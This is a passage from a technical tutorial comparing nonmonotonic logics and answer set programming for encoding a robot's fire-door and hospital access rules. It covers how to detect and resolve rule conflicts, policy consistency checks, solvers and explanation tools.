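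If someone then adds that garage doors are an exception to the rule that fire doors have windows, every kind of door is abnormal in some way. In one minimal model the robot is at a ward door, which it may open, so the prohibition no longer follows. Default logic avoids this if the prohibition has ¬ward in its justification, because the robot relies on the door not being a ward door without concluding anything about its kind. But relying on unrecorded assumptions also led default logic to conclude that both arms were usable. Poole argues that recording assumptions causes problems in examples like the birds, and not recording them causes problems in examples like the arms.

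Answer set rules run only forwards, so they don't infer from permission to open a door that there is no smoke behind it. The L in the autoepistemic smoke rule blocks the same inference. In default logic, the one-way rule door ∧ smoke : true / forbidden blocks it too, but creates a new danger when a report is partial. Suppose that during an evacuation a corridor alarm establishes smoke behind door 1 or door 2. With the strict implication, permission to open door 1 implies that the smoke is behind door 2, which forbids opening door 2. There are two extensions, each permitting a different door, so the robot gets skeptical permission for neither. With the one-way rule, neither *smoke1* nor *smoke2* follows from the report, so nothing blocks either permission. The robot may open both doors although it knows that one of them has smoke behind it. The autoepistemic encoding has the same fault, but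 the disjunctive answer set program does not.

A writer can avoid both problems by recording the alarm as a warning about every door it might concern:

- W: corridorAlarm → warning1 ∧ warning2
- door1 ∧ warning1 : true / forbidden1
- door2 ∧ warning2 : true / forbidden2

The robot then leaves both doors shut and draws no conclusion about where the smoke is. This also covers the case of smoke behind both doors, which circumscription and the disjunctive program exclude. The same method works in the other languages, but it may close a safe escape route. The stricter permission from the first case, which requires a report of clear air, also keeps both doors shut, as long as the robot refuses to open a door when it has no verdict.

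### The verdicts side by side

The table gives the skeptical conclusions from the unrepaired encodings, except where a repair is noted. The circumscription encoding uses the cancellation axiom and lets *smoke* vary, and the autoepistemic ward rules have no L before the ward.

| Case | Default logic | Circumscription | Autoepistemic logic | Answer set program | Classical list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
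| Evacuation, silent smoke detector | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed | no verdict |
| One of two arms broken | both usable | at least one usable | both usable | one usable, but not settled which | not both usable |
| Door to ward A or ward B | no verdict | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden once the exceptions are ruled out |
| Does permission imply "no smoke"? | yes | yes | no | no | yes, but proving permission already required "no smoke" |
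| Evacuation, smoke behind door 1 or door 2 | neither allowed; both allowed with the one-way smoke rule | neither allowed | both allowed | neither allowed | at least one forbidden |

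## Detecting and resolving conflicts between rules

Rules can also conflict when every sensor works and the robot has all the facts. Suppose the building is a hospital and two departments each add a rule. The transport department allows a robot escorting a patient to open fire doors normally. The infection control team normally forbids opening a door to a quarantined area. Neither department says which rule takes precedence when a fire door leads to a quarantined area.

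### Two rules that nobody ranked

In the answer set program with `ab1` and `ab2`, the departments add

```
-forbidden(D) :- door(D), escort(D), not forbidden(D).
forbidden(D)  :- door(D), quarantine(D), not -forbidden(D).
ab1(D)        :- door(D), escort(D).
```

The first two rules correspond to normal defaults. The third disables the general prohibition for escorts. Suppose the robot brings a patient to door 1 while the area behind it is under quarantine, with no evacuation and no smoke. If we guess `forbidden(d1)`, the escort rule is blocked and the quarantine rule derives `forbidden(d1)`. If we guess `-forbidden(d1)`, the quarantine rule is blocked and the escort rule derives `-forbidden(d1)`. The program therefore has two answer sets, one for each verdict.

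The same conflict looks different in other encodings:

| Encoding | Result | What reveals the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Default logic, normal defaults | Two extensions | Counting the extensions |
| Circumscription, unranked abnormalities | Two minimal models, so no verdict | The missing verdict |
| Autoepistemic logic, each rule blocked by belief in the opposite | Two expansions | Counting the expansions |
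| Answer set program above | Two answer sets | Counting the answer sets |
| The same program without the last `not` in the first two rules | No answer set | The solver's output |
| Classical implications | A contradiction | A consistency check |
| Cedar, with a `permit` and a `forbid` policy | forbidden | Nothing, because `forbid` always wins |

Each independent conflict doubles the number of answer sets, so k conflicts give 2ᵏ. Ten doors with both an escort and a quarantine give 1,024 answer sets, and twenty give more than a million. These are too many to review one by one, but a list of the affected doors and the two conflicting rules contains the same information.

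A solver can answer a skeptical query without listing all the answer sets. To check whether every answer set permits opening door 1, a user can add the constraint `:- -forbidden(d1).`, which removes the answer sets that permit it. Any answer set that remains is a counterexample.

### Reading a verdict from several answer sets

Reiter's own view, as Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, describe it, was that a reasoner selects one extension and works within it until new information forces a change. For a robot this would usually mean taking the first answer set that the solver finds. Two robots with the same rules and facts could then treat the same door differently. To avoid this, the software needs a fixed policy for turning a collection of answer sets into an action:

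| Policy | All permit | They disagree | One answer set, no verdict | No answer set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open if every answer set permits it | opens | stays shut | stays shut | opens |
| Open if at least one permits it | opens | opens | stays shut | stays shut |
| Open unless every answer set forbids it | opens | opens | opens | stays shut |

The first policy is the most cautious as long as the program has an answer set. If it has none, every skeptical query succeeds, as with a default theory that has no extension, and only this policy permits the action. The query method makes this problem easy to miss. If the software adds `:- -forbidden(d1).`, finds no answer set and reports "permitted", the action may really be permitted, or the program may have had no answer set even before the constraint was added. The software must therefore run the program without the constraint first and stop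 if there is no answer set.

The second policy is not always safe here either. *Resolving Constraint-Induced Inconsistencies in ASP Using lambda-Extensions* (Thevapalan and Kern-Isberner, 2025) uses a definition under which a program whose rules without `not` derive a contradiction has one answer set, which contains every literal. At least one answer set then permits opening the door, and checking that an answer set exists would not catch the problem.

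When the answer sets conflict, the robot can also keep the door shut and call an operator. In default logic, a rule cannot normally refer to what other extensions contain. In *Reasoning credulously and skeptically within a single extension*, Delgrande and Schaub translate a theory into one with a single extension, where each conclusion is labelled with the set of defaults that produced it. A rule can then compare the labelled conclusions and call the operator if they differ. The translation works for semi-monotonic theories, which include all theories with only normal defaults.

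Even a skeptical conclusion can rest on disputed reasoning. Suppose opening the door is forbidden in one answer set and allowed for an escort in the other. When it is forbidden, staff normally keep out of the corridor, and when it is allowed, porters normally clear the corridor for the patient. Both answer sets then contain "the corridor is empty", so a skeptical robot may drive through at full speed, even though each argument relies on a verdict that the other answer set rejects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such results floating conclusions and reports John Horty's view that they are acceptable when the benefit of drawing a conclusion far outweighs the harm of an error, but not when errors are serious. For the corridor, a sensor reading would be a better basis than either argument.

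### The Yale shooting problem

Defaults can also produce extensions that the rule writer never imagined. Morgenstern, in *Nonmonotonic Logics*, points out that multiple extensions are useful for representing reasonable disagreements, but that defaults can interact to produce odd ones. The best-known example comes from Hanks and McDermott, who wanted to express that facts normally stay true over time. Without such a default, someone faces the frame problem of having to state separately every fact that each event leaves unchanged, such as that eating breakfast does not put a person to sleep.

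In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person with it. The axioms are

holds(alive, s₀)
holds(loaded, result(load, s))
holds(loaded, s) → ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ holds(dead, result(shoot, s))
holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, e, s) → holds(f, result(e, s))

Here s₀ is the starting situation, and result(e, s) is the situation after event e happens in s. The last axiom means that a fact f remains true after an event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event. Circumscription then minimises ab. The person should die, but there are two minimal models:

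| | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun no longer loaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| Only abnormality | Being alive does not survive the shot | The gun does not stay loaded during the wait |

Each model has one abnormality, and neither abnormality includes the other, so circumscription does not prefer the intended model. It implies only that the person is alive or dead at the end. Hanks and McDermott found the same two results in Reiter's default logic and in McDermott's nonmonotonic logic.

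A robot's planner can make this mistake with smoke. Smoke behind a door corresponds to the loaded gun, a clear corridor to the living person, and opening the door to the shot. In the unintended model, the smoke disappears while the robot waits, so the corridor stays clear after the door opens. A planner that accepts any model will classify waiting and then opening the door as a safe plan.

A reviewer looking for rules with opposite conclusions would miss this conflict, because the theory has only one default. Two instances of that default conflict through their consequences. The gun cannot stay loaded if the person is to stay alive, so one of the two instances must be abnormal.

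Researchers have repaired the example in several ways. Yoav Shoham preferred the models in which abnormalities occur as late as possible, so the gun stays loaded until the shot. Lifschitz changed circumscription to let a writer minimise earlier abnormalities first. Baker and Ginsberg proposed in *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (1989) that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about. In the reasoning system John Pollock describes in *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, inferences from known causes take precedence over the assumption that facts persist. The shot therefore defeats the inference that the person stays alive, while nothing defeats the inference that the gun stays loaded. *Reasoning about Action* (2011) gives an argument-based version that resembles default logic but excludes the unintended result.

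Hanks and McDermott were not satisfied with the first two repairs. They thought the preference for late abnormalities was the real theory of reasoning about time, and that circumscription merely restated it. The preference also fails in other cases. They note that if years pass between the wait and the shot, it is reasonable to assume that the gun is no longer loaded. If a robot shuts a door at midnight and finds it open at six, the preference implies that the door opened just before six, for which there is no evidence.

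An answer set program avoids the unintended result if the writer states persistence as a one-way rule: "a fact stays true if it was true and `not` abnormal". No rule makes the gun abnormal during the wait, so it stays loaded. The program cannot reason backwards from survival after the shot to conclude that someone unloaded the gun. The writer still has to test sequences of events as well as single situations, because rules that give the right decision for every door can still lead to wrong predictions about what happens after one opens.

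### Exceptions and specificity

The simplest way to resolve the hospital's conflict is to write the exception into a rule, for example by adding `not quarantine(D)` to the escort rule. This works well for two rules, but with five permissions and six prohibitions there are 30 pairs to consider, and each new rule adds more.

Preferring the more specific rule requires no extra statements, but it does not settle this conflict, because neither an escort nor a quarantine is a special case of the other. It can also be unclear whether one case is more specific than another. Logicians distinguish strong specificity, where every A is a B, from weak specificity, where A's are only normally B's. Every penguin is a bird, but an escort robot may only normally be a hospital robot, so the rule writer has to decide whether weak specificity is enough for the escort's rules to win.

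Rintanen argues in *On Specificity in Default Logic* (1995) that the principle of preferring more specific rules is too weak for default theories in general. Brewka objects in *Reasoning About Priorities in Default Logic* (1994) that methods based only on specificity neglect other relevant criteria. One such criterion is authority. A cleaning contractor's rule about one particular door is more specific than the fire service's rule about all doors, but that should not make it override the fire service's rule.

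*Expressing Preferences in Default Logic* (Delgrande and Schaub, 2002) uses two examples to distinguish specificity from preference. In the specificity example, animals normally walk, birds normally fly and penguins normally swim. If a particular penguin is afraid of water, we do not apply the rule for birds and conclude that it flies. In the preference example, Canadians normally speak English, people in Québec normally speak French, and people in northern Québec normally speak Cree. If someone from northern Québec does not speak Cree, it is reasonable to try French next, and then English.

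The fire-door rules need the second kind of ordering. When a drill switches off the evacuation permission, the general prohibition should return. A method designed for the birds-and-penguins example may give the robot no verdict during a drill.

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) use both specificity and time to resolve conflicts in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*. Their dialogue agent, SocialBot, follows people's changing instructions about their private information. If a user called Karli says that her medical records are private and later allows the agent to tell her husband about her prescriptions, the later, narrower permission becomes an exception. If she first permits the agent to share her health conditions with her children and later says not to share her medical records at all, the later prohibition cancels the earlier permission, even though the permission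 is narrower. A narrower prohibition, such as not telling her husband about her prescriptions, always limits a broader permission, whichever came first. Where Karli has given no permission, the agent can treat sharing as forbidden.

These rules work well for one person who changes her mind, but less well for running a building. Olson and colleagues compare rules by how broad their actions are, and use the circumstances only to determine whether a rule is active. If "during an evacuation" is a circumstance, the general prohibition and the evacuation permission concern the same action, so the later one takes precedence. A manager who reissued the general prohibition would then unintentionally cancel the evacuation permission.

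### Explicit priorities

The hospital can instead state that the quarantine rule ranks above the escort rule. Delgrande and Schaub show that this needs no new kind of logic. They give each default α : β / γ a name n and replace it with three:

- α ∧ ok(n) : β / γ ∧ ap(n)
- ok(n) : ¬α / bl(n)
- ¬β ∧ ok(n) : true / bl(n)

Here ok(n) means that the default's turn has come, ap(n) that it has been applied, and bl(n) that it cannot apply, either because its prerequisite does not follow or because something contradicts its justification. For the hospital, the writer makes ok(quarantine) true from the start and adds

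ap(quarantine) ∨ bl(quarantine) → ok(escort)

The escort rule then cannot apply until the quarantine rule has applied or turned out not to apply. If there is a quarantine, *forbidden* follows first and blocks the escort rule, leaving one extension. If there is no quarantine, the robot may open the door.

Because the ranking is now part of the theory, it can depend on circumstances or be a default. The hospital could state that quarantine normally outranks escort, but not when the patient's heart has stopped. In law, the principles that rank laws must also be ranked. Newer laws normally override older ones, and laws from a higher authority override those from a lower one. When the two principles conflict, authority takes precedence.

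Priorities become controversial when one rule depends on another's conclusion. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, work through a standard puzzle about a corporal who receives three orders in winter. The Captain, who has the lowest rank, orders that the heat be on. The Major orders that the window stay shut. The Colonel, who has the highest rank, orders that the window be open whenever the heat is on. Different methods give different results:

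| Method | Result | Order disobeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: keep applying the highest-ranked order whose condition holds | heat on, window shut | Colonel's |
| Reduction: guess a result, then check it by rank | heat on, window open | Major's |
| Optimisation: first choose the highest-ranked orders that can be obeyed together | window shut, no order to turn on the heat | Captain's |

The greedy method applies the Major's order first, because the heat is not yet on and the Colonel's order does not apply. When it then applies the Captain's order and the heat goes on, the window must already stay shut. The reduction method starts from the assumption that the heat is on, so the conditions of all three orders hold and the Colonel's order overrides the Major's. The optimisation method leaves the heat off, because the corporal can then obey both senior officers.

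Each method therefore breaks a different officer's order. The greedy method breaks the most senior officer's, which seems hard to defend if the ranks mean authority. Gerhard Brewka and Thomas Eiter, like Horty, favour having the heat on and the window open. Delgrande and Schaub's method gives no preferred extension for a puzzle of the same form. They regard the ranking as incoherent because it requires the reasoner to consider the top rule first, but that rule cannot apply until the bottom one has.

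The methods give the same result for the escort and quarantine rules, whose conditions are both facts. A rule writer can avoid the puzzle by checking that no rule depends on the conclusion of a lower-ranked one. If such a dependency is unavoidable, the specification has to include both the ranks and the method the software uses.

Ranking also works only between rules that conflict. Horty points out in *Defaults with priorities* (2007) that a more specific rule should sometimes suspend another without contradicting it, but he leaves the problem open. For example, maintenance at the fire door lifted the general prohibition without permitting anything. Unlike a ranking of verdicts, an abnormality predicate can express this kind of exception.

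### Testing a whole policy in AOPL

The Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), which Gelfond and Jorge Lobo designed in 2008, has priorities built in. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, describe and extend it. In AOPL, `normally` marks a default, a rule without it is strict, and `prefer(d2,d1)` means that d2 overrides d1. A program translates the policy into answer set rules. In lightly simplified notation, the hospital's policy is

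```
d1: normally -permitted(open(D)) if door(D)
d2: normally  permitted(open(D)) if door(D), evacuation
d3: normally  permitted(open(D)) if door(D), escort(D)
d4: normally -permitted(open(D)) if door(D), quarantine(D)
s1:          -permitted(open(D)) if door(D), smoke(D)
prefer(d2,d1)
prefer(d3,d1)
```

Gelfond and Lobo call a policy consistent if its translation has at least one answer set in every possible state of the world, and categorical if it always has exactly one. At a given door, evacuation, escort, quarantine and smoke can each be present or absent, which makes 16 states. The policy has exactly one answer set in each of the eight states with smoke. Without smoke, it has two answer sets in the three states that combine a quarantine with an escort, an evacuation or both, and one in the other five. It is therefore consistent but not categorical.

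The test has found a conflict that neither department considered, over whether a robot may open the door to a quarantined area during an evacuation. Adding `prefer(d4,d3)`, so that quarantine outranks escort, leaves two ambiguous states, and then adding `prefer(d2,d4)`, so that evacuation outranks quarantine, removes them.

The same question arises in the answer set program at the start of this section, but it is harder to notice. The quarantine rule does not apply once a permission has been established, while the evacuation rule applies even if something forbids opening the door. The program therefore has only one answer set, in which evacuation takes priority. That may be the right outcome, but nobody chose it, and counting answer sets would not reveal the conflict.

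A categorical policy can still be faulty. If one department adds `prefer(d3,d4)` and another adds `prefer(d4,d3)`, rules `d3` and `d4` disable each other whenever the conditions of both hold. With an escort and a quarantine but no evacuation or smoke, the translation has exactly one answer set, which contains no verdict. An AOPL policy may also imply that the robot is obliged to open a door it is not permitted to open. AOPL treats permission and obligation separately, so this is not a logical contradiction and the policy passes the test, although no robot could obey it. A writer can add rules connecting permission and obligation, or search directly for such conflicts.

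A policy's consistency has to be checked before an action's compliance. Tummala and Inclezan call an action strongly compliant if every answer set permits it, non-compliant if every answer set prohibits it, and underspecified if no answer set does either. If there is no answer set, an action meets all three definitions. They avoid this by assuming that policies are categorical, and they regard an ambiguous policy as a sign of faulty design.

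### Penalties

Weak constraints let the solver choose between conflicting rules by minimizing the total penalty for breaking them. Suppose breaching the quarantine has a penalty of 3 and each escorted patient left waiting adds 2. If one patient is waiting, the robot keeps the door shut. If two are waiting and could go through together, the penalty for waiting is 4, so the robot opens the door. Putting the quarantine on a higher priority level prevents this, but then no number of waiting patients can outweigh one breach. If the total penalties are equal, the program again has several optimal answer sets.

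Tummala and Inclezan add penalties to AOPL for a different purpose. Their agent has a clear policy but may break it to reach an important goal, such as rescuing someone. Each prohibition or obligation can carry a penalty, usually of 1 to 3 points in their examples. The program also records which rule the agent broke at each step, which would be hard to do with ordinary weak constraints.

In one traffic example, a self-driving agent must cross a small map with a "Do not enter" sign and a stopped school bus. In emergency mode it minimises time first and penalties second, and its plan takes 30 time units and collects 15 penalty points. In non-emergency mode the order is reversed, and the plan takes 67 time units and breaks no rules. The penalties only help the agent choose between ways of breaking the policy; they do not determine what the policy requires. The method guarantees the best plan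 only if the policy is consistent and categorical.

To protect people, Tummala and Inclezan assign a much larger penalty, such as 50, to rules about pedestrians and school buses, and add a constraint that forbids any plan with such a penalty. In one test, an earlier system, which ignored policies in emergencies, drove on while pedestrians were crossing. The new system stopped for them, which made the plan one step longer. In 13 traffic scenarios, the new system took between about 4 and 19 seconds to find a plan, while the earlier one took less than 2. But in a simpler domain of rooms and doors, the new system took under half a second, while the earlier one took 2 to 4.

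If every available plan would harm someone, a constraint that forbids harmful actions leaves no answer set, and the agent has no plan. The controllers may then replace it with a weak constraint that minimises the number of harmful actions. The people who write the policy should decide whether to allow a machine to make that trade-off before the case arises.

### Stopping at a conflict: Catala

Statutes often state a general rule in one section and its exceptions in others. The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky argues in *A Logic for Statutes* (2017), mainly from US tax law, that default logic represents this structure better than classical logic does. In classical logic, the formal version of the general rule must include exceptions that lawmakers put elsewhere. With defaults, each formal rule can match one provision, so a lawyer can more easily check it and update it when the law changes.

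Catala, a programming language that Denis Merigoux and colleagues designed for turning statutes into code, builds on this idea. A definition in Catala has a base case and a list of exceptions, which may have exceptions of their own. The program evaluates the exceptions first:

- If exactly one applies, its result is the answer.
- If none applies, the program uses the base case, provided that its condition holds.
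- If two or more apply, the program reports a conflict and stops.

At the hospital, the escort permission and the quarantine rule could both be exceptions to the general rule about fire doors. When both apply, Catala would produce an error instead of two extensions or an arbitrary choice. The writer can resolve the conflict by making the quarantine rule an exception to the escort permission. Catala's original definition counts the exceptions that apply without comparing their results, so even two exceptions with the same result cause an error.

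Raising an error when rules conflict is useful in a tax or benefits office, where an official can look at the case and a programmer can correct the code. But a robot with a patient beside it still has to do something, so the software around the rules needs a fallback, such as keeping the door shut and calling a nurse. It is better to find the conflict before the robot reaches the door.

### Checking constraints for all admissible facts

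Testing a program on past cases may miss a conflict that arises only from a rare combination of facts. Thevapalan and Kern-Isberner illustrate this with a simplified medical program:

```
leukaemia     :- anaemia, not skinAbnormal.
melanoma      :- lesion, not swollenNodes.
chemo         :- leukaemia, not immunosuppressed.
immunotherapy :- melanoma, not autoimmune.
:- chemo, immunotherapy.
```

The constraint forbids prescribing the two treatments together. For a patient with only anaemia, the program recommends chemotherapy. For a patient with anaemia and a lesion, it derives both treatments, so the constraint leaves the program with no answer set. Each treatment rule is reasonable by itself, and the two cancers rarely occur together, so tests on ordinary patients would probably not reveal the fault.

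Their method examines the rules without needing any patient data. For each constraint, it looks for a set of rules that could derive everything in the constraint's body at the same time. A set counts as a possible conflict if

- no rule in it requires something that another excludes with `not`,
- the conditions that the rules require do not contradict each other, and
- no rule's conclusion is something that a rule in the set excludes with `not`.

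The chemotherapy and immunotherapy rules meet all three conditions. To repair the conflict, an expert adds a condition to one of the rules so that they can no longer apply together:

```
chemo :- leukaemia, not immunosuppressed, not melanoma.
```

Immunotherapy now takes precedence when both cancers are suspected. The algorithm can suggest conditions, but the expert decides which treatment takes precedence. Thevapalan and Kern-Isberner prove that once no possible conflicts remain, the constraints never remove an answer set, whatever admissible facts someone supplies. The check can raise false alarms because it does not test whether the program's other rules prevent the conditions from occurring together.

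In earlier work they used the same approach for rules with directly opposite conclusions, such as the escort and quarantine rules without their last `not` conditions. For these two rules, the repair would add `not quarantine(D)` to the escort rule or `not escort(D)` to the quarantine rule. They argue that this is better than blocking each rule whenever the opposite conclusion is established. Their example is a program that treats people as free of a peanut allergy if they have had no reaction, and as allergic if they test positive. If each rule is blocked by the other's conclusion, the program has two answer sets for a person with a positive test and no reaction, and in one of them this person can eat peanuts. Adding "and has not tested positive" to the first rule leaves only the correct answer.

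The guarantee covers only constraints without `not`, so at the fire door it applies to `:- open(D), forbidden(D).` but not to the stricter `:- open(D), not -forbidden(D).`, which requires an established permission. It also excludes facts that appear in a constraint. If door `d1` is already logged as open, `open(d1)` is such a fact, and the program may still have no answer set. The method does not cover choice rules, which a planner needs, or rules that defeat themselves through a cycle, such as those for the ring of three doors. Thevapalan and Kern-Isberner are working on a separate theory for such cycles.

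## Solvers, explanation tools and proof checking

All the conflict checks need software that finds answer sets or proves that none exist. Of the four nonmonotonic languages, only answer set programming has solvers that are widely used and still maintained. Rule writers who use the other three usually translate their rules into a form that another solver accepts.

| Language | What to run | Latest release |
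|---|---|---|
| Answer set programming | clingo | 5.8.3, November 2026 |
| Answer set programming | DLV2 | 2.1.2, October 2023 |
| Answer set programming | s(CASP) | 1.1.4, undated |
| Default logic | Translation into an answer set program | Same solvers |
| Circumscription | Translation into a disjunctive answer set program, or a dedicated propositional solver | Same solvers for the translation |
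| Autoepistemic logic | Translation into quantified Boolean formulas | Depends on the solver |
| Classical logic | Z3 or cvc5 | Z3 5.3.4 in development, November 2026 |

### Answer set solvers

clingo combines two programs: gringo, which grounds the rules, and clasp, which searches for answer sets. Potassco, the project that develops clingo, published version 5.8.3 at the start of November 2026. The changes in an earlier release, which Fedora's *clingo-5.8.1-1.fc43* (2026) lists, included fixes for crashes and for the calculation of bounds on integer variables. A safety record should therefore state which version produced a verdict.

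clasp can compute skeptical and credulous conclusions directly. Potassco's *clasp* calls these modes "cautious" and "brave". In cautious mode, clasp finds one answer set, then repeatedly looks for another that lacks at least one of the remaining conclusions. If ten doors each have the unranked conflict between an escort and a quarantine, it needs at most 11 answer sets instead of all 1,024. If the program has no answer set, clasp reports that, so the user does not mistake a broken program for a permission.

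DLV first appeared in 1997, and its current version combines the grounder I-DLV with the solver WASP. According to DLVSystem's *DLV download*, it is free for academic and non-profit use, but companies must request a commercial licence.

s(CASP) works backwards from a query to the facts, as Prolog does, and returns only the part of an answer set that supports the query. Wielemaker, Arias and Marple, in *Goal directed ASP solver*, provide it as an add-on for SWI-Prolog. A successful query shows only that some answer set contains the conclusion. In the escort and quarantine conflict, the queries `forbidden(d1)` and `-forbidden(d1)` both succeed. To establish a skeptical permission, the software must check that the program has an answer set and that the query `not -forbidden(d1)` fails.

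### Running the other three languages

In the 1990s, two research systems worked on default theories directly. DeReS computed extensions and XRay answered credulous queries, but neither appears to have a recent release. Today, if every fact, prerequisite, justification and conclusion is a literal, the writer can translate the defaults one by one into an answer set program. For theories with more complex formulas, the translator dl2asp first uses a classical solver to find which formulas imply which others, then writes an answer set program that includes the results.

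These translations cover propositional theories. First-order default logic is not semi-decidable, because to apply a default, a program must establish that nothing contradicts the default's justification. A long enough search will find any contradiction that exists, but if there is none, the search may never end. GK, which MaRDI portal's *DLV2* lists as an implementation of full first-order default logic, must therefore either risk running forever or stop some searches early and risk missing an exception.

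Circumscription is close to disjunctive answer set programming because both select minimal models. The prohibition door ∧ ¬ab1 → forbidden becomes

```
forbidden ; ab1 :- door.
```

If the policy minimises every predicate, the answer sets of such a program are exactly the minimal models. A policy that varies some predicates needs a longer encoding, which the translator circ2dlp can generate. Dedicated solvers such as circumscriptino also handle propositional circumscription. For rules with variables, a tool can try to eliminate the second-order quantifiers with Doherty and colleagues' algorithm, then pass the result to a classical solver.

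The ranked version of the fire-door rules also runs in clingo without a translator. A choice rule leaves every predicate open, constraints state the classical rules, and weak constraints minimise the abnormalities in order of rank:

```
door.
{forbidden; evacuation; smoke; ab1; ab2}.
:- door, not ab1, not forbidden.
:- door, evacuation, not ab2, forbidden.
:- door, smoke, not forbidden.
:~ ab2. [1@2]
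:~ ab1. [1@1]
```

The optimal answer sets give the three wanted verdicts. With several doors, however, the weak constraints count abnormalities. If one model has a single abnormal door and another has two different abnormal doors, clingo rejects the second, while circumscription may keep both models. The robot then draws a conclusion that circumscription would leave open.

For autoepistemic logic, researchers have used solvers for quantified Boolean formulas. These are propositional formulas with "for every truth value" (∀) and "for some truth value" (∃). Let T contain the fact *door* and the rule door ∧ ¬L evacuation → forbidden, let x stand for L evacuation, and let v stand for the truth values of the ordinary propositions. An expansion exists exactly if this formula is true:

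∃x [(x → ∀v (T → evacuation)) ∧ (¬x → ∃v (T ∧ ¬evacuation))]

The first half of the formula requires *evacuation* to follow if the robot assumes that it believes there is an evacuation, and the second half requires it not to follow otherwise. In this example, only x = false satisfies both halves, which matches the calculation by hand. QUIP, a system from around 2000, produced such formulas for autoepistemic logic, default logic and circumscription.

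### How hard the tasks are

The table gives the worst-case difficulty of the main tasks for propositional rules. For answer set programs, the difficulty is relative to the size of the program after grounding.

| Language | Is there a set of conclusions? | Does a statement hold in at least one? | Does it hold in all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic (sets of conclusions are models) | NP | NP | coNP |
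| Answer set programs without disjunction | NP | NP | coNP |
| Answer set programs with disjunction | Σ₂ᵖ | Σ₂ᵖ | Π₂ᵖ |
| Default logic | Σ₂ᵖ | Σ₂ᵖ | Π₂ᵖ |
| Autoepistemic logic | Σ₂ᵖ | Σ₂ᵖ | Π₂ᵖ |
| Circumscription | NP | Σ₂ᵖ | Π₂ᵖ |

Each task is among the hardest in its class. In NP, every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. For an answer set program without disjunction, the evidence is an answer set, which a computer can check by building the reduct and deriving its conclusions. In coNP, every "no" answer has such evidence. For example, one answer set that doesn't permit the robot to open the door refutes the claim that every answer set does.

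Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, where even checking a guess can be as hard as an NP or coNP problem. In default logic, checking a guessed extension involves testing whether justifications are consistent with everything the robot believes. In circumscription, checking a guessed model involves showing that no other model has less abnormality. Most researchers expect these tasks to be harder than those in NP, but nobody has proved it.

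Most fire-door programs are much easier to solve than the table suggests. If a program has no cycle through `not` and no choices or disjunctions, a solver can find its single answer set in polynomial time.

Some published lower bounds on running times for such problems assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, so those bounds no longer have that support. The classes in the table do not depend on the hypothesis.

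### What grounding costs

The size of a program after grounding can matter more than its complexity class. If a grounder replaces the variables in every way possible, the result can grow with the number of objects raised to the power of the number of variables in a rule, as *Automated Hybrid Grounding Using Structural and Data-Driven Heuristics* (2025) explains. Suppose a building has 10 robots and 90 doors, and two doors in the same corridor must never be open at once:

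```
{open(R,D)} :- robot(R), door(D).
:- open(R,D), open(S,E), sameCorridor(D,E).
```

The constraint has four variables, so with 100 objects it has 100⁴ = 100 million instances. Many are meaningless, such as those in which a door opens a robot. The grounder gringo uses what *EZSMT Version 3, Matured* (2026) calls "intelligent grounding", which simplifies the ground program without changing its answer sets. If the facts list 200 pairs of doors that share a corridor, only 10 × 10 × 200 = 20,000 instances can affect the answer sets.

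The writer can reduce this further by leaving the robots out of the comparison:

```
isOpen(D) :- open(R,D).
:- isOpen(D), isOpen(E), sameCorridor(D,E).
```

The first rule has 900 useful instances and the second has 200, for a total of 1,100. If the rules must also cover every minute of a day, the total rises to about 1.6 million. The three original fire-door rules have one variable each, so 90 doors give only 270 instances.

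s(CASP) avoids grounding altogether and can reason with constraints on numbers, such as a distance below two metres. *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* uses it for drone navigation partly for this reason (2026). A search that works backwards can be slow, however, so *An Approach to the Abstract Interpretation of Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (2026) analyses s(CASP) programs before they run and tests whether the information speeds them up.

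### Explaining a verdict

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. For a robot that opened a fire door, part of the evidence should be an explanation of why the rules allowed it. s(CASP) produces one from its search, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) notes that such explanations can be translated into ordinary language. For an evacuation with a silent smoke detector, the explanation would amount to this:

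- The robot may open door 1, because
  - it is at door 1,
  - there is an evacuation, and
  - nothing establishes that there is smoke behind door 1.

An investigator can see from the last line that the permission relied on the absence of a report. If the rule had required `-smoke(D)`, the explanation would have shown a report of clear air instead.

Other tools explain answer sets that a solver has already found. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (2026) surveys methods for answering questions such as "why is this statement in the answer set?" One method draws a graph in which some statements support a conclusion and others attack it. Another finds a smallest set of assumptions that the answer set depends on, then builds a tree of reasons from them.

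An explanation of one answer set can mislead if there are others. In the escort and quarantine conflict, a tool could use one answer set to justify the permission, citing the escort and the absence of an established prohibition. It could use the other to justify the prohibition equally well. The investigator needs to know that both answer sets exist before accepting either explanation.

SMT solvers such as Z3 and cvc5 can explain a classical conclusion with an "unsatisfiable core". The user adds the negation of the conclusion, and the solver returns a set of rules and facts that contradict it. If the negation of "allowed" contradicts the permission rule, the evacuation report and the report of clear air, those three are enough to prove "allowed". Because classical logic is monotonic, they remain enough whatever else the robot learns. An explanation from an answer set program may stop being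 valid if somebody later reports smoke.

### When there is no answer set

If a program has no answer set, there is nothing for such a tool to explain, and the solver may report only "unsatisfiable". A common cause at the fire door is that the rules derive both verdicts. The writer can find the doors concerned by replacing `-forbidden` with an ordinary predicate, `allowed`, and adding

```
clash(D) :- forbidden(D), allowed(D).
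```

The program no longer fails when its rules produce both verdicts for a door. Its answer set lists each such door, and the robot's software must not open it.

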